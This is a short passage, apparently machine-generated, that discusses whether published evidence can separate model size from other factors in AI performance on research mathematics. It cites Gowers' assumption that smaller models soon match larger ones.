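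The published evidence favors the argument against scale, but only because it can't separate the effect of model size from the effects of other factors. Everything the developers have disclosed is compatible with a large effect of size. Gowers assumes that a much smaller model can usually do next year what a large one does this year. If that holds for research mathematics, size may affect how soon a model finds a new solution more than whether a smaller one ever could.
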